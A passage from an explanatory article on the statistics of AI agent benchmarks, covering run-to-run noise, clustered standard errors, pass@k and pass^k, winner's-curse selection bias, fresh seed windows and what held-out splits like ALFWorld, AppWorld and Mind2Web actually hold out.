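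The same reasoning applies to the software repairs. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which implies that E[p(1 − p)] and Var(p) were both about 0.11. A single run's score would then estimate performance on similar new repairs with a standard error of about 2.1 points, and averaging 36 runs would reduce that error only to 1.5 points.

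### Tasks built from the same template

The formula for new tasks assumes that each task is a separate draw. Many benchmarks instead build several task instances from one template, such as "order a laptop with these options", by changing the environment seed. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues ran the following numbers of episodes:

| Benchmark | Tasks or templates | Seeds for each | Episodes |
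|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, small web pages | 125 | 5 | 625 |
| WorkArena L1, office software | 33 | 10 | 330 |
| WebArena, copies of real websites | 812 | None available | 812 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56.4% on WorkArena L1, with a stated standard error of 2.7 points. That standard error would be right if the 330 episodes were independent, but they come from only 33 templates, and an agent that can't handle a certain form will probably fail on it with every seed.

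The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how similar outcomes within a group are. It is 0 if knowing the template doesn't help predict the outcome and 1 if all instances of a template end the same way. With g instances per template, the variance for new templates is 1 + (g − 1)ρ times the variance for independent episodes. If ρ were 0.5, that factor would be 5.5. The standard error would then be 6.4 points for new templates and 1.9 for new instances of the same 33 templates, rather than the stated 2.7.

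Researchers can calculate the standard error without guessing ρ. When all groups are the same size, they take the standard deviation of the 33 templates' success rates and divide it by the square root of 33. This is the simplest form of clustered standard error, and it treats each template, rather than each episode, as one independent observation.

The same measure can describe repeated runs of a single task. In the example with 134 games, half of the variance in outcomes lies between games, so ρ is 0.5. When ρ is close to 1, almost every task ends the same way each time, and a researcher learns little from repeating it. Mustahsan and colleagues (2025) propose the intraclass correlation as a measure of an agent's consistency and find that it varies with task complexity and model capability.

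An agent's score can vary by several points between runs with different seeds. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) introduced 116 task templates for Android apps, with the seed choosing details such as names and dates. The best agent at the time completed 30.6% of the tasks in one run, and 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% in three other runs on different seeds. With only 116 tasks, the standard error of one run can easily be 3 or 4 points, so three equally difficult seeds could often produce scores this far apart.

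In a second, more informative experiment, Rawles and colleagues ran a few of the tasks 20 times with one seed and 20 times with varying seeds. With the fixed seed, the agent never succeeded on tasks that involved adding or editing something, but with varying seeds it completed some of them fairly often. The difference was statistically significant for adding an expense and for editing a note. From the fixed-seed runs alone, a researcher would have confidently estimated a success rate of zero on tasks the agent could often do with other seeds.

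A paper should state whether its repeated runs used new environment seeds. Wang and colleagues describe a grid of ten seeds for each of their 33 tasks, but their scores come from three runs per task, or 99 episodes. Those three runs would measure how an agent copes with different instances if each used a new seed, but only the model's own randomness if they all used the same one.

### Success at least once and success every time

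Repeated runs also allow researchers to report more than an average. The average, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If the agent succeeded in c of m runs on a task, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) again counts the possible choices, here of k runs out of m. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

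Suppose an agent succeeds in five of ten runs. Of the 120 ways to choose three of those runs, ten contain only failures and ten contain only successes. So pass@3, the share with at least one success, is 110/120, or 92%, and pass^3, the share with only successes, is 10/120, or 8%. Cubing the 50% success rate would give 12.5% for pass^3. On average, that shortcut overestimates the chance of succeeding in all three runs.

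The two measures can distinguish agents with the same average. An agent that always completes half of its tasks and never completes the others scores 50% on all three measures. An agent with a 50% chance on every task also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@3 is 87.5% and its pass^3 is 12.5%. The repair agents were somewhere in between:

| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
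| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

DeepSWE-preview solved more than half of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but fewer than one in six on every attempt. Subtracting pass^2 from pass@1 also gives E[p(1 − p)], which determines run-to-run noise. A reader who has both figures can therefore work out the standard error on the fixed set, even if the paper doesn't report it.

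Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting all three measures. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) argue against pass@k for agents that operate apps by clicking and typing. A user can test five versions of a program written by a model and discard the four that fail, but can't take back four messages that an agent sent to the wrong person before getting the fifth right. When failed attempts can't be undone, the success rate of a single attempt matters more.

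They also show that an agent can turn a high pass@k into a high score without looking at the screen. They recorded a leading model's successful attempts and wrote a script of about one megabyte that replays the same clicks and keystrokes. If a task always starts in the same state and responds in the same way, the script succeeds whenever at least one of the k recorded attempts succeeded. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is the model's pass@k.

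| Agent | OSWorld | MobileWorld | DigiWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 70.6% | 32.7% | 45.7% |
| Blind replay script | 71.1% | 41.5% | 6.9% |

The desktop benchmark OSWorld and the phone benchmark MobileWorld start each task from a fixed state. The MobileWorld result covers only 96 of its 201 tasks, because the researchers couldn't run the others reliably. DigiWorld, the researchers' own benchmark, changes the app's contents and appearance between episodes, and the script failed there on almost everything except simple navigation.

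Replay can also show whether an environment has changed. BrowserGym includes an agent that repeats recorded actions on the same seeds and displays how its new prompts differ from the old ones. If a web page now looks different, a researcher can see the change instead of inferring it from a lower score. The software also records package versions and dates, so later users can trace the cause of a change.

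### Error bars for a benchmark with several layers

DigiWorld contains 387 task templates, called scenarios, in 15 Android apps. Each scenario can appear with different details, stored data, visual themes and starting screens, which gives more than 3.2 million combinations. That is too many to inspect by hand, so D'Oro and colleagues wrote programs to remove combinations in which the task was impossible or already complete. They recommend that every benchmark that generates its tasks have such checks, realistic apps, a sealed environment that resets fully, and success tests that read the app's internal data instead of judging a screenshot.

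Their statistical advice starts with the success rate on one combination. The usual 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. After three successes in three runs, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, avoids this. For R runs with success rate p, and z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2R ± z × √(p(1 − p)/R + z²/4R²)) / (1 + z²/R)

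After three successes in three runs, the Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 44% to 100%. In simulations based on DigiWorld results with three runs, the usual interval contained the true rate 25% of the time, and the Wilson interval about 95% of the time.

For the whole benchmark, they use a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results:

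1. Within each app, draw scenarios at random, with replacement, until there are as many as before.
2. For each scenario, redraw the details, stored data, themes and starting screens in the same way.
3. For each resulting combination, redraw the runs.
4. Calculate the success rate for each app and average the 15 rates.

The researchers repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In a simulation, they checked how often the interval contained the true score:

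| What the method redraws | Intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 17% |
| Runs and combinations | 56% |
| Runs, combinations and scenarios | 95% |

An interval based only on repeated runs therefore missed the true value five times out of six. How often it misses depends on how much the scenarios differ in difficulty. In a simulation with smaller differences, intervals made by redrawing only the runs contained the true value 60% of the time. The full method's intervals contained it 100% of the time, which means they were wider than necessary. The full method keeps the 15 apps fixed, so its intervals don't account for how performance might differ on other apps.

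In April 2026 the researchers tested three leading models on DigiWorld. The intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlapped widely, and GPT-5.4 was clearly behind both. Changing a single feature, such as the theme, shifted success rates by 9 to 21 points on average, but much of that may be noise. According to the paper's calibration, almost all of the variation between combinations of the same scenario comes from the small number of runs. It is unclear how many runs there were, because the evaluation protocol specifies 20 per combination, while an appendix describes the DigiWorld data as having three.

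### Training seeds and evaluation noise

Comparisons of training methods have one more source of variation, the training seed. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured it separately from the others. The agents were small neural networks, not language models, and had to find and pick up a red ball in a grid world called XLand-MiniGrid. Reveron-Fonseca trained one type of network with memory and one without, using the same 30 seeds for both, tested each of the 60 finished agents on 64 maps, and repeated every test three times with new sampling seeds.

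This design makes it possible to tell the sources apart. If one agent does better than another on all maps and in all repetitions, the training seed is responsible. If all agents fail on the same map, the map is hard. If one agent gets different results on the same map, the cause is evaluation noise. For s training seeds, m maps and r repetitions, the variance of the average score is

V(seed)/s + V(seed × map)/(sm) + V(noise)/(smr) + V(map)/m

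where V(seed × map) reflects the fact that different agents find different maps difficult. The last term counts only if the claim is about new maps. On a fixed set of maps it is the same for both types of network and cancels out in a comparison. More repetitions shrink only the noise term, so testing one trained agent a thousand times reveals nothing about how another training seed would have turned out.

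About ten training seeds per type were enough to detect a 10-point difference in the final success rate. Another common measure records only whether an agent has "acquired" the task, defined here as scoring at least 75% in two consecutive tests during training. Each test consisted of one attempt on each of 32 maps, so an agent close to the threshold could pass or fail by luck. Reveron-Fonseca found that evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variation in this yes-or-no result, and that detecting the same 10-point difference with it would take about a hundred seeds.

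The network with memory beat the one without by 25 points, far more than noise could explain. It was also about four times larger, and it could track how many steps had passed, which helps when an episode ends after 32 steps. On 64 new maps, a network of the same size without memory came within 3.3 points of it once the researcher supplied the step count. Running more seeds would have made the estimate of the 25-point gap more precise, but it would not have shown that most of the gap came from having the step count.

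## Fresh seed windows as a check on overfitting

As the example of ten equally good versions showed, the version that scores best on a set of tasks tends to do worse on new ones. Builders can cause this just by trying different prompts, memory settings and step limits on the same episodes and keeping the best scorer, even if nobody cheats or looks at a single episode.

### The best of twenty equal variants

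Suppose a builder tries twenty variants of an agent on a fixed set of 100 episodes, and every variant has a 50% chance of completing any episode. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the highest of the twenty will average about 59%, which is 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. On 100 new episodes, that variant's expected score is still 50%.

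For K equally good variants with true success rate p and standard error σ, the expected best score is

p + κ × σ × √(1 − r)

The factor κ grows slowly with the number of variants, from 1.16 for five to 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. The correlation between the variants' scores, r, matters because variants of one agent tend to score poorly on the same episodes. If a set contains many easy episodes, all twenty scores rise together, which doesn't give any variant an advantage over the others.

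| Variants tried | Best score if r = 0 | If r = 0.5 | If r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 54% | 52% |
| 20 | 59% | 57% | 53% |
| 100 | 63% | 59% | 54% |

Correlation between agents' results can't remove the problem entirely, because agents also vary from run to run. In the earlier example of 134 games, half of the variance in outcomes was between games, so r would be about 0.5 even for twenty identical copies of one agent.

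In practice variants differ in quality, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula from animal breeding to calculate how much. If the variants' true success rates have a standard deviation of s, and the part of the noise that they don't share has a standard deviation of e, the real share of the lead is s² / (s² + e²). With twenty variants that average 50%, and e = 5 points:

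| Spread of true rates (s) | Best score | True rate of that variant | Real share of its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 59% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 points | 60% | 51% | 14% |
| 5 points | 63% | 57% | 50% |
| 10 points | 71% | 67% | 80% |

Late in a project most changes are small, so s is small and most of the lead is luck.

Hu and Tang measured this effect in systems that improve themselves. A small language model repeatedly rewrote the instruction it worked from, for tasks such as sorting questions into categories or solving school maths problems. In each round it wrote four new versions, and a program scored them on a fixed selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current version. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were real improvements, depending on the setting. The researchers also scored the instructions on 600 questions that had no influence on these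 decisions. After 11 to 20 rounds, the score on the selection set was too high by the following amounts, beyond any gap that the starting instruction already had:

| Questions in the selection set | Average excess |
|---|---|
| 16 | 13.6 points |
| 64 | 7.2 points |
| 256 | 1.7 points |

A version that wins partly by luck may also hold back later progress, because each new version has to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang found a pattern consistent with this but did not isolate the cause. Their tasks were single questions, but the same arithmetic applies to agent episodes. Agent builders often select on fewer than 100 episodes.

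### Reporting the best of several

The original ALFWorld results show how much choosing agents by their performance on the evaluation games might raise scores on small sets. For their main results, Shridhar and colleagues chose the best of eight agents for each task type by its score on the evaluation games. In another table, they chose by the score at the end of training. Averaged over the six task types, agents chosen by their scores on the games in unfamiliar rooms completed 67% of those games, while agents chosen by training score completed 51%.

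The 16-point gap is an unreliable measure of selection bias because something besides the selection method must have differed between the two tables. On the task of cooling an object, the agent picked by training score did better, 100% against 91%, which would be impossible if both tables came from the same evaluation of the same eight agents. Still, luck alone could produce a gap of this size. On 24 games, the best of eight equally good agents with a true success rate of 50% would score about 64% on average.

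Picking the best of several candidates is a good way to build an agent, as *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, shows. Agents can score their own work on development cases, while hidden cases determine the final score. Choosing one of eight attempts by development score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random attempt (95% interval 5.1 to 7.6). Choosing by hidden score would have gained about twice as much, but users can't see the hidden results. Choosing by development score also clearly beat a random attempt on newly created cases.

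A paper that reports a "best of eight" should therefore state the number of candidates and which episodes were used to choose between them. It should also report the average score of all eight and the chosen candidate's score on episodes that had no influence on the choice. Without these figures, a reader can't tell a 6-point gain that users will get from a 13-point gain that appears only on the episodes used to make the choice.

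### How to run a fresh window

When a program generates tasks from environment seeds, new episodes are cheap, so researchers can set some aside for a final check.

1. Before development begins, divide the seeds into windows that don't overlap. For example, seeds 1 to 500 could be for development, 10,001 to 10,500 for selection and 20,001 to 20,500 for the final test. Record the version of the generator too.
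2. Study failures and rewrite the agent on the development window, and compare the finalists on the selection window.
3. Freeze the agent. This includes the model version, prompts, tools, stored memories, retry logic, step limit and temperature, as well as the reporting rule.
4. Run the frozen agent once on the final window. Decide beforehand which technical failures, such as a server outage, allow an episode to be repeated.
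5. Report the score on the selection window, the score on the final window, and the difference.
6. Retire the final window. Once its results have influenced a later version of the agent, that version needs a new window, though the old one is still useful for development.

The difference in step 5 mixes two things. The score may fall because it was inflated, or because the new episodes happen to be harder. Running the starting agent, or another agent that nobody selected, on both windows helps to separate them. In this invented example, the final agent's score fell by 6 points:

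| | Selection window | Fresh window | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 45% | 48% | +3 |
| Final agent | 59% | 53% | −6 |
| Improvement | 14 points | 5 points | −9 |

The starting agent did better on the fresh episodes, so they were probably a little easier. Selection therefore inflated the improvement by about 9 points, more than the final agent's own drop suggests. Hu and Tang tested a similar check, which scored the starting and current instructions on 64 unused questions. The check removed the bias on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

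### How many episodes a window needs

Suppose a builder has added hints to the prompt that suit the selection episodes, so that the agent's true success rate is 59% on episodes like those and 50% on new ones. To detect the drop, each window needs

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / Δ²

episodes, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, Δ is their difference, and z₁ and z₂ are 1.96 and 0.84 as before, for p < 0.05 and 80% power. The result is 7.84 × (0.2419 + 0.25) / 0.0081, or about 480 episodes per window. A researcher who tests only for a fall, and not for a rise, needs about 375.

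| Episodes per window | Smallest drop with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 50 | 28 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 480 | 9 points |
| 1,500 | 5 points |

Many held-out sets are at the small end of this range. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026), which measures whether agents improve by studying records of their own earlier work, has 40 held-out office tasks and treats effects below 17.5 points as unresolved.

Larger windows don't make it easier to detect inflation that comes purely from luck, because the inflation shrinks as the selection window grows. The best of twenty equal and independent variants would score about 54% on 480 episodes, compared with 59% on 100. The expected drop on a fresh window of the same size is then 4 points instead of 9, and in both cases it would reach p < 0.05 only about one time in five. A drop that isn't significant is therefore poor evidence that selection did no harm. The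 fresh score is still useful, because it is an unbiased estimate of how the agent does on new episodes of the same kind.

The selection window also has to be large enough to pick a good agent. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) are among the few who tested this, in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*. They trained small neural networks to control one engine of a simulated lunar lander while a partner controlled the others. After every 100 training episodes, they scored the agent on the same 50 seeds and saved it if its score was the highest so far.

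To decide how many seeds to use, they scored checkpoints (saved stages) of several agents on 100 seeds. They took pairs of successive checkpoints in which the later one had scored higher, and applied a paired test to ten seeds, then twenty, and so on. With 50 seeds, the test could distinguish improvements of the usual size from noise at the 5% level.

This calibration covers one comparison at a time. A full training run includes roughly a hundred evaluations, and the saved checkpoint is the one with the highest score, so some of its apparent advantage is luck. Simmons and colleagues avoided reporting that inflated score by taking their main results from separate games, nearly all with simulated partners that the agents had never played with.

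### What happened on fresh seeds

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, followed most of the procedure. The study searched for extra rewards that would help small neural networks learn to solve grid-world puzzles. It used two search methods: CMA-ES, which proposes new candidates near earlier good ones, and random search, which ignores earlier results. Each method tried 120 candidates on two puzzles, with three training seeds per puzzle. Metoyer then retested the top three from each method with ten fresh seeds per puzzle, chose one winner per method, and ran the two winners on another twenty. The plan, including the seeds and statistical tests, was in a public repository before the search began.

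The score was the average success rate during training, from 0 to 1:

| Search method | Scores in the search | Scores on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.71, 0.69, 0.68 | 0.59, 0.60, 0.50 |
| Random search | 0.61, 0.58, 0.51 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.62 |

When retested, all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower, as the selection argument predicts, but all three random-search finalists scored higher, which selection can't explain. Metoyer retested each group on a different set of seeds, so one group may have drawn harder seeds than the other. Scoring the same unselected agent on every set would have helped show whether this happened. The search scores alone would have put CMA-ES ahead by 0.71 to 0.61, but in the final test its winner was not significantly better than the random-search winner on either puzzle.

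A fresh window can also support the original scores. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RE-0*, trained a language model to write control programs for simulated robot arms. If the model scored below 80% on a task after the first round of training, they could train it further. They made these decisions with the same 50 seeds that they used for the reported scores, so selection and test were not separate. They disclosed this and ran the untrained model and the first-round models again on 50 seeds that nobody had used:

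| Task | Untrained, reported seeds | Untrained, fresh seeds | First round, reported seeds | First round, fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restacking cubes | 4 | 3 | 31 | 28 |
| Assembling a nut | 2 | 3 | 44 | 45 |
| Lifting with two arms | 2 | 5 | 38 | 42 |
| Opening a door | 48 | 47 | 50 | 50 |
| Wiping up a spill | 34 | Not reported | 50 | 49 |
| Stacking cubes | 50 | 50 | No training | No training |

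The first-round models completed 213 of 250 episodes on the reported seeds and 214 of 250 on the fresh ones. It is reassuring that the score did not drop, but not surprising, because nobody had picked these models from many candidates. The retest did not include the model most likely to have an inflated score, which is the restacking model after further training. Its training ended because it completed 40 of 50 episodes, exactly the 80% needed to stop.

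Fresh environment seeds test one finished agent, and the training method may be less reliable than that agent. Zhang and colleagues' original spill-wiping model completed 49 of 50 episodes on fresh seeds. When they repeated the training with two other training seeds, each new model completed 33 of 50, about the same as the untrained model. The original score is valid for that model, but it is not a good reason to expect the same from the next model trained this way.

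Seed ranges that don't overlap may already have been used. In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) trained language models to cancel a planned purchase when the evidence or permission behind it disappears, and to keep purchases that still have support. The seed windows didn't overlap: 1000 to 3999 for training, 100000 to 100149 for validation, and 400100 to 400199 and 400400 to 400499 for two held-out sets.

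Yet Abouzahra warns that the held-out sets are not an untouched final test, because the training tasks and the benchmark developed alongside earlier evaluations. A model trained on the original tasks wrongly cancelled 26 of 34 actions that still had another source of support. Models trained on an enriched set that included such cases each cancelled at most one. If the earlier failures prompted the enrichment, which Abouzahra does not rule out, a good score on the same 34 cases would partly reflect knowledge of the test. A list of seed ranges doesn't show what the builders had already seen, so a paper should also state when they first ran each window and what they changed afterward.

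### Reusing a test set thousands of times

The builder in the example with twenty variants could have written down all twenty in advance. Most builders instead use each result to decide what to try next, which can inflate scores much faster.

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and someone who knows none of the answers submits 100 random answer sheets. The best sheet will get about 63% right. If the person then flips every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and takes the majority answer across all the sheets for each question, the combined answers will get about 79% of these questions right, but still only 50% of new ones. A builder who tests many small changes separately and then merges all the ones that raised the score does something similar.

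For n questions and k submissions, the possible inflation grows roughly as √(log k / n) if all submissions are fixed beforehand, and as √(k / n) in the worst case if each can depend on earlier scores. Two 2015 papers that Hu and Tang cite for this theory also propose ways to limit how much each submission reveals. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork and colleagues keep the test set behind a program that compares the test score with the training score. If the two are close, it returns the training score. Otherwise, it returns the test score with random noise added. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard that changes a team's score only when a new submission beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. The possible error then depends on the logarithm of the number of submissions.

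Later evidence suggested that researchers had little need for these remedies. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two long-used image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one and 11 to 14 points on the other, but models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. They attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images rather than overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, where teams see their scores on one test set during the contest and are ranked on another at the end. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

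These results don't carry over to small agent benchmarks, mainly because image test sets are much larger. With 10,000 images and a true accuracy of 95%, the best of a thousand equally good and independent models would score only about 0.7 points above its true accuracy. With 134 games and a true success rate of 60%, the best of twenty such agents would score about 8 points above its true rate, or nearly 6 if their scores had a correlation of 0.5. The theoretical remedies don't help much at that size either. The error bound for Blum and Hardt's leaderboard, with k submissions and n games, is proportional to the cube root of log(kn) / n, which for 100 submissions on 134 games is about 0.4, or 40 percentage points.

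The available measurements support this. Hu and Tang found an average excess of 7 points with 64 questions, and in Metoyer's retest one search method lost its lead over the other. *OWE-Bench* shows that selection can still find better attempts, so builders can keep using small sets. But they shouldn't publish the winning score from one as an estimate of how the agent will do on new tasks.

### What new seeds leave untested

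Once researchers publish a seed window, anyone can train an agent on it, and an agent may be able to memorise even a few hundred tasks. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with generated levels. In one experiment, they trained neural-network agents on levels in a fixed order. An agent moved to the next level when it completed one and returned to the start when it failed. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing general.

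In another experiment, the researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents trained on small sets did much better on those levels than on new ones, and in some games this gap closed only with about 10,000 training levels. Those networks learned from scratch, so that figure may not apply to language models. But the replay script that D'Oro and colleagues tested in 2026 shows that memorisation can still produce a high score on fixed episodes.

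Keeping the final seeds secret until the test is over helps prevent overfitting to them. Researchers can also draw the seeds at random after freezing the agent, so that nobody could have trained on them deliberately. If the generator is public, however, builders can still create as many similar tasks as they like. Training on those is legitimate when the aim is to do well on that generator's tasks, but the score is then weaker evidence about anything else.

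Fresh seeds also can't reveal a weakness that the generator never tests. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested agents that carry out project steps as a user requests them. The user later cancels some of these steps. They fixed their evaluation seeds in the scripts and never used them for tuning. In two set-ups, a separate program matches each request to a step in the plan and tells the agent whether it may carry out that step. One of the two also blocks forbidden actions.

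The generator words each request with one of a few templates. The researchers had another language model reword the requests and ran the same 64 seeds again:

| Set-up | Projects without an error, original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 41% | 50% |
| Checklist of finished steps | 62% | 61% |
| Program gives instructions | 92% | 58% |
| Program gives instructions and blocks actions | 100% | 78% |

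The instructions' 30-point lead over the checklist disappeared. Nearly all of the matching program's new mistakes came from one rewording: "place the main equipment order" became "the major equipment acquisition", which led the program to choose a different equipment step. Thousands of fresh seeds would not have exposed this mistake, because the generator would have used its original wordings every time.

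## Held-out task splits and what "unseen" means

A new seed changes the details of a task but not its type. To test whether an agent can handle another type of task, researchers use a held-out split: they exclude that type from training and tuning and use it only for scoring. The meaning of the score depends on what they excluded.

| What researchers hold out | What the agent meets in the test |
|---|---|
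| An instance | A kitchen it knows, with the mug in another place |
| A room or site | A kitchen or a shopping website it has never used |
| An application | A payment app that was absent from training |
| A task type | Cooling an object, after training only on heating and cleaning |
| A domain | Government websites, after training on shopping and travel |

Holding out something higher in this order doesn't automatically hold out everything below it. An agent can meet a new type of task in a kitchen it knows well, or a familiar type of task in a new kitchen.

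### Matching the split to the claim

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, argue that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out tasks should differ from the training tasks. They distinguish four levels of generality and checked 17 agent benchmarks against them:

| What the agent is meant to handle | What developers should hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable hold-out |
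|---|---|---|
| Tasks from one fixed source | New examples from that source | 1 of 1 |
| One kind of task under changing conditions | Examples that differ from the training examples | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain, such as the web | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks passed, even though Kapoor and colleagues also gave credit for hold-outs that developers had only announced. Seven had no hold-out and no stated plan for one. The remaining five must have had a hold-out that was too similar to the training tasks for the benchmark's purpose. These counts involve some judgement, because many benchmark papers didn't make clear how general an agent the benchmark was meant for, and Kapoor and colleagues had to guess.

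Their main example is WebArena, which tests agents on copies of real websites and has no held-out set. In 2024 the agent STeP led the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. STeP contained hand-written procedures for the benchmark's tasks. To open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, it added "/user/" and the user's name to the web address. This procedure would fail if the site changed the format of its addresses. Even if each procedure had only a 2% chance of failing on a changed site, an agent that used 30 of them in a task would avoid failure only 55% of the time.

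Kapoor and colleagues don't accuse STeP's developers of cheating, since the developers aimed to combine procedures for tasks known in advance. But someone choosing an agent for other websites would learn little from the 35.8% score. A test on new websites would have exposed STeP's reliance on these procedures, because none of them would have worked there. A test on altered versions of the same websites would have partly exposed it.

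Tests of the second kind have since appeared. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, describe a system that turns one simulated shop into 200 versions, each built on the one before, with 3,000 tasks in total. An update may add a service such as paying in instalments, add a shortcut to information that used to take several steps to reach, or remove a tool. The system then changes everything that depends on the update and creates tasks that fit the new version.

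In these tests, agents that remembered their experience with earlier versions often used fewer tools but completed fewer tasks, because some of their memories were out of date. A fixed benchmark could not have revealed this. Such tests were still rare in 2026, and Li and colleagues knew of only one earlier benchmark that deliberately changed an agent's tools.

### What three well-known splits hold out

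Shridhar and colleagues define an ALFWorld task instance by its task type, object, receptacle (the place where the object must go) and room. The "seen" set repeats combinations from training but changes where the objects are, how many there are and what they look like. For example, an agent may repeat a training task in the same bedroom, but with two blue pencils on a shelf instead of three red ones in a drawer.

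In ALFWorld, "unseen" refers to the rooms, which are always absent from training and have different layouts and receptacles. The six types of task are the same as in training, and the agent may already have practised putting the same object in the same kind of receptacle.

In AppWorld, an agent writes code that calls the APIs of nine simulated everyday apps, such as Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. The benchmark has 250 scenarios, each with three similar tasks. *ProST* (2025) lists 105 tasks for training, 60 for validation, 168 in the normal test set and 417 in the challenge set. Each scenario's three tasks stay in the same set.

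The normal test set has new scenarios from the same source as the training tasks. Tasks in the challenge set need APIs from apps that appear only at test time, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on agents that adapt after release. *ExpHarness* (2026) calls the same 417 tasks the "Compositional" split and describes them as a test of coordinating several apps. Both descriptions can be true, so a low score is hard to interpret. The agent may have failed because an app was new to it or because the task involved a longer chain of steps.

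*Mind2Web* (2023) collects tasks that people carried out on real websites. The training set has 1,009 tasks from 73 websites, and there is a separate test set for each of three levels of generalization.

| Test set | Tasks | New to the agent | Shared with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | 252 | The task | The website, and probably similar tasks |
| Cross-website | 177 | The website | The domain, and possibly similar tasks |
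| Cross-domain | 912 | The domain and all its websites | No websites or tasks |

Researchers still use these three settings, for example in *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026), but the names don't determine which episodes a paper runs. *AdaptAgent* (Verma, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) lists 174, 142 and 694 tasks for the three sets.

Their experiments also gave agents one or two human demonstrations from each test website or domain, then scored them on its remaining tasks. The websites were absent from the original training, but the agents had seen them in the demonstrations before the test. This is a reasonable way to measure how quickly an agent adapts, but the scores shouldn't be compared with those of an agent that had no demonstrations.

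Splits at a higher level give less precise estimates, because they contain fewer independent examples of what they hold out. Suppose an agent completes half of its tasks on average, and its success rate varies between websites with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the 177 cross-website tasks were independent, the standard error of the agent's measured success rate would be 3.8 points. But they come from only ten websites, so the standard error is about 6 points when the result is used to estimate success on other new websites. The cross-domain set has five times as many tasks but only two domains. If success rates varied as much between domains, the standard error for a third domain would be at least 10 points. Two domains are also too few to estimate that variation reliably.

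### One benchmark, four meanings of "unseen"

Some recent papers hold out task types on ALFWorld instead of rooms, and they don't all hold out the same ones.

*Principles That Guide, Actions That Inform* (Ye, Xu et al., 2026) removes two ALFWorld task types from training (examining an object under a lamp and putting away two objects) and tests on the standard 134 games in unfamiliar rooms. It labels the 99 games of the four remaining types "seen" and the other 35 "unseen". All 99 "seen" games are therefore "unseen" in ALFWorld's original sense. The paper states this clearly, but copying only its column headings into another table would mislead readers.

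*Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also holds out the two-object tasks, but along with the object-cooling tasks rather than the lamp tasks. *Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) defines a task as out-of-distribution if its goal template, the pattern behind its wording, is absent from the training data.

| Work | "Unseen" or out-of-distribution on ALFWorld |
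|---|---|
| Shridhar and colleagues | All six task types, in new rooms |
| Ye and colleagues | Lamp and two-object tasks, in new rooms |
| Liu and colleagues | Cooling and two-object tasks |
| Park and Kwon | Goal templates absent from training |

An agent in Ye and colleagues' study trained on four types of task and then solved 30 of the 35 held-out games (86%). The larger of two models in Liu and colleagues' study, trained with a standard method, also scored 86% out-of-distribution. A reader might conclude that the two agents handle new types of task equally well.

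But the held-out games aren't equally hard. Ye and colleagues also tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, without training it on ALFWorld. Based on its results by type, it solved about 27% of the lamp and two-object games and 49% of the cooling and two-object games. Both pairs were equally "unseen" for this model, so the 22-point difference comes entirely from the choice of types.

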